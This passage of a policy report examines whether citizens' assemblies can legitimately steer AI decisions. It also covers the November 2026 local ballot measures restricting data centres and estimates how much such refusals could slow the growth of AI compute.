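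A small assembly is more likely than a large one to have a majority that disagrees with the public. If 60% of the population supports a rule, the chance that most members of a purely random group oppose it is about 14% in a group of 29 and below 1% in a group of 150. Organisers reduce this risk by balancing the group for age, gender and other characteristics, but they cannot balance it for every opinion. People who answer a letter about AI may also differ from those who ignore it.

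Critics object that ordinary people do not understand AI. Ovadya and colleagues agree that the public should not make technical decisions, but point out that many decisions about AI depend on values, and that assemblies can question experts. Rose would similarly let the public set priorities and have experts carry them out. This division is harder to maintain when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. An assembly can decide that a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster is too high, but its members have to trust experts to estimate the risk. Whoever chooses those experts could therefore influence the assembly's decision.

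Vergne says that assemblies can keep up with technological change, but his main example, France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, took more than eight months. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. An assembly like that could write general rules for releasing models, but it could not respond to an emergency in days, as the US government tried to do when it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A permanent assembly could meet sooner or agree in advance what should happen in an emergency.

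The lack of a mandate is harder to overcome. Nobody elects the members of an assembly, and citizens who dislike their decision cannot vote them out. If an assembly's decisions were binding, it would fail the fifth condition for steering unless a parliament or the voters could overrule it. If its decisions are advisory, politicians can adopt only the ones they like. The French convention made 149 proposals, and Vergne says that more than 60% are now policy, but in February 2021 the convention's own members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

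Ireland has dealt with this problem by giving voters the final decision. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in 2018. In 2024, large majorities rejected two amendments based on a later assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording. Voters do not always agree with an assembly, even one that resembles them, so a referendum is a real check on its power.

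Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes that a council of 100 citizens choose among constitutions for AI models. Developers would have to adopt one to win federal contracts. This would give citizens much more influence than they have had over Claude's constitution. But the plan would need the government's continued support, and a developer with enough private customers could refuse to take part.

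The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that more participation is the right aim. Himmelreich argues that it uses a lot of resources, and would rather make existing government bodies more democratic. The cost is a reasonable concern, since even Snohomish County's small assembly needed donations from five foundations.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the congressional elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured restrictions in 40 of them. These figures come from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections.

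The lower figure of 33 restrictive measures out of 45 comes from an incomplete count in Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which used its own rule for which measures to include. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* published the count the morning after the vote, when six more restrictive results looked likely and five places had not reported. Redbud's later total was 44 results against data centres and one in favour, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

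Bonatesta gives the following breakdown.

| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a complete ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, often only on large data centres | 12 |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, compulsory public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected plans for particular sites | 6 |
| Opposed data centres in an advisory vote | 9 |
| Rejected a new review requirement, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 |

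Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says that every place except Harwood banned data centres or stopped all planned ones. But more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. Where enough signatures force a binding vote, a council cannot avoid the question, so these measures reached about Level 4. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voters to approve any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over half a million gallons of water a day.

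WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta a year earlier. Participants in a company's forum have no comparable power over its decision-makers.

People voted for these limits mainly because they feared higher electricity bills, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). They also worried about noise, pollution and water, and resented officials' secrecy about projects. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and lorries, nearly 80% of voters backed restrictions. Supporters of data centres warned that towns would lose jobs and tax revenue. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation puts investment in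 Ohio's data centres at $40 billion through 2030.

The voters were not necessarily against AI. Angela Huffman, who helped organise the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said she did not oppose AI in general. The ballots also did not let voters say which models a data centre should train or what safety tests those models should pass.

### Whether local refusal slows frontier AI

The votes will have little effect on data centres that already have permission. WVXU expects most of these projects to go ahead in Ohio, where more than 200 data centres are planned or under construction. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects existing approvals. It predicts that new capacity will become slower and harder to build while demand stays strong, which would make existing sites more valuable. The votes could therefore help the five companies that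 already own most of the world's AI compute.

Many of the new limits apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts. On the assumptions used earlier, a data centre of that size could run about 18,000 H100 chips, which would complete a training run of 10^25 operations in 16 days and one of 10^26 in 162 days. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 needed less than 10^26 operations, so a developer could train a similar model without exceeding 25 megawatts. It would still need far more capacity for experiments and for serving customers, but it could spread that work over many sites.

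A developer can also build in the next county or in another country. If local refusals reduced the world's AI compute by 5% while the total tripled every year, growth would make up the loss in about 17 days. A 30% reduction would take about four months to make up. Refusals would matter more if they spread widely enough to lower the growth rate. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the world would have 42% less of it after three years.

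That would take action by whole states or countries. The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts statewide on the 2027 ballot. Developers could still build in other states, but they would lose one of the largest American markets for data centres.

For now, local votes are more likely to change where and how companies build. After the election, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge to be more open with communities and avoid straining their power and water supplies. A town whose site a developer badly wanted could try to demand more, such as independent safety tests of the models trained there. But few towns could check the results, and state law may forbid such conditions, as SB 53 probably does in California.
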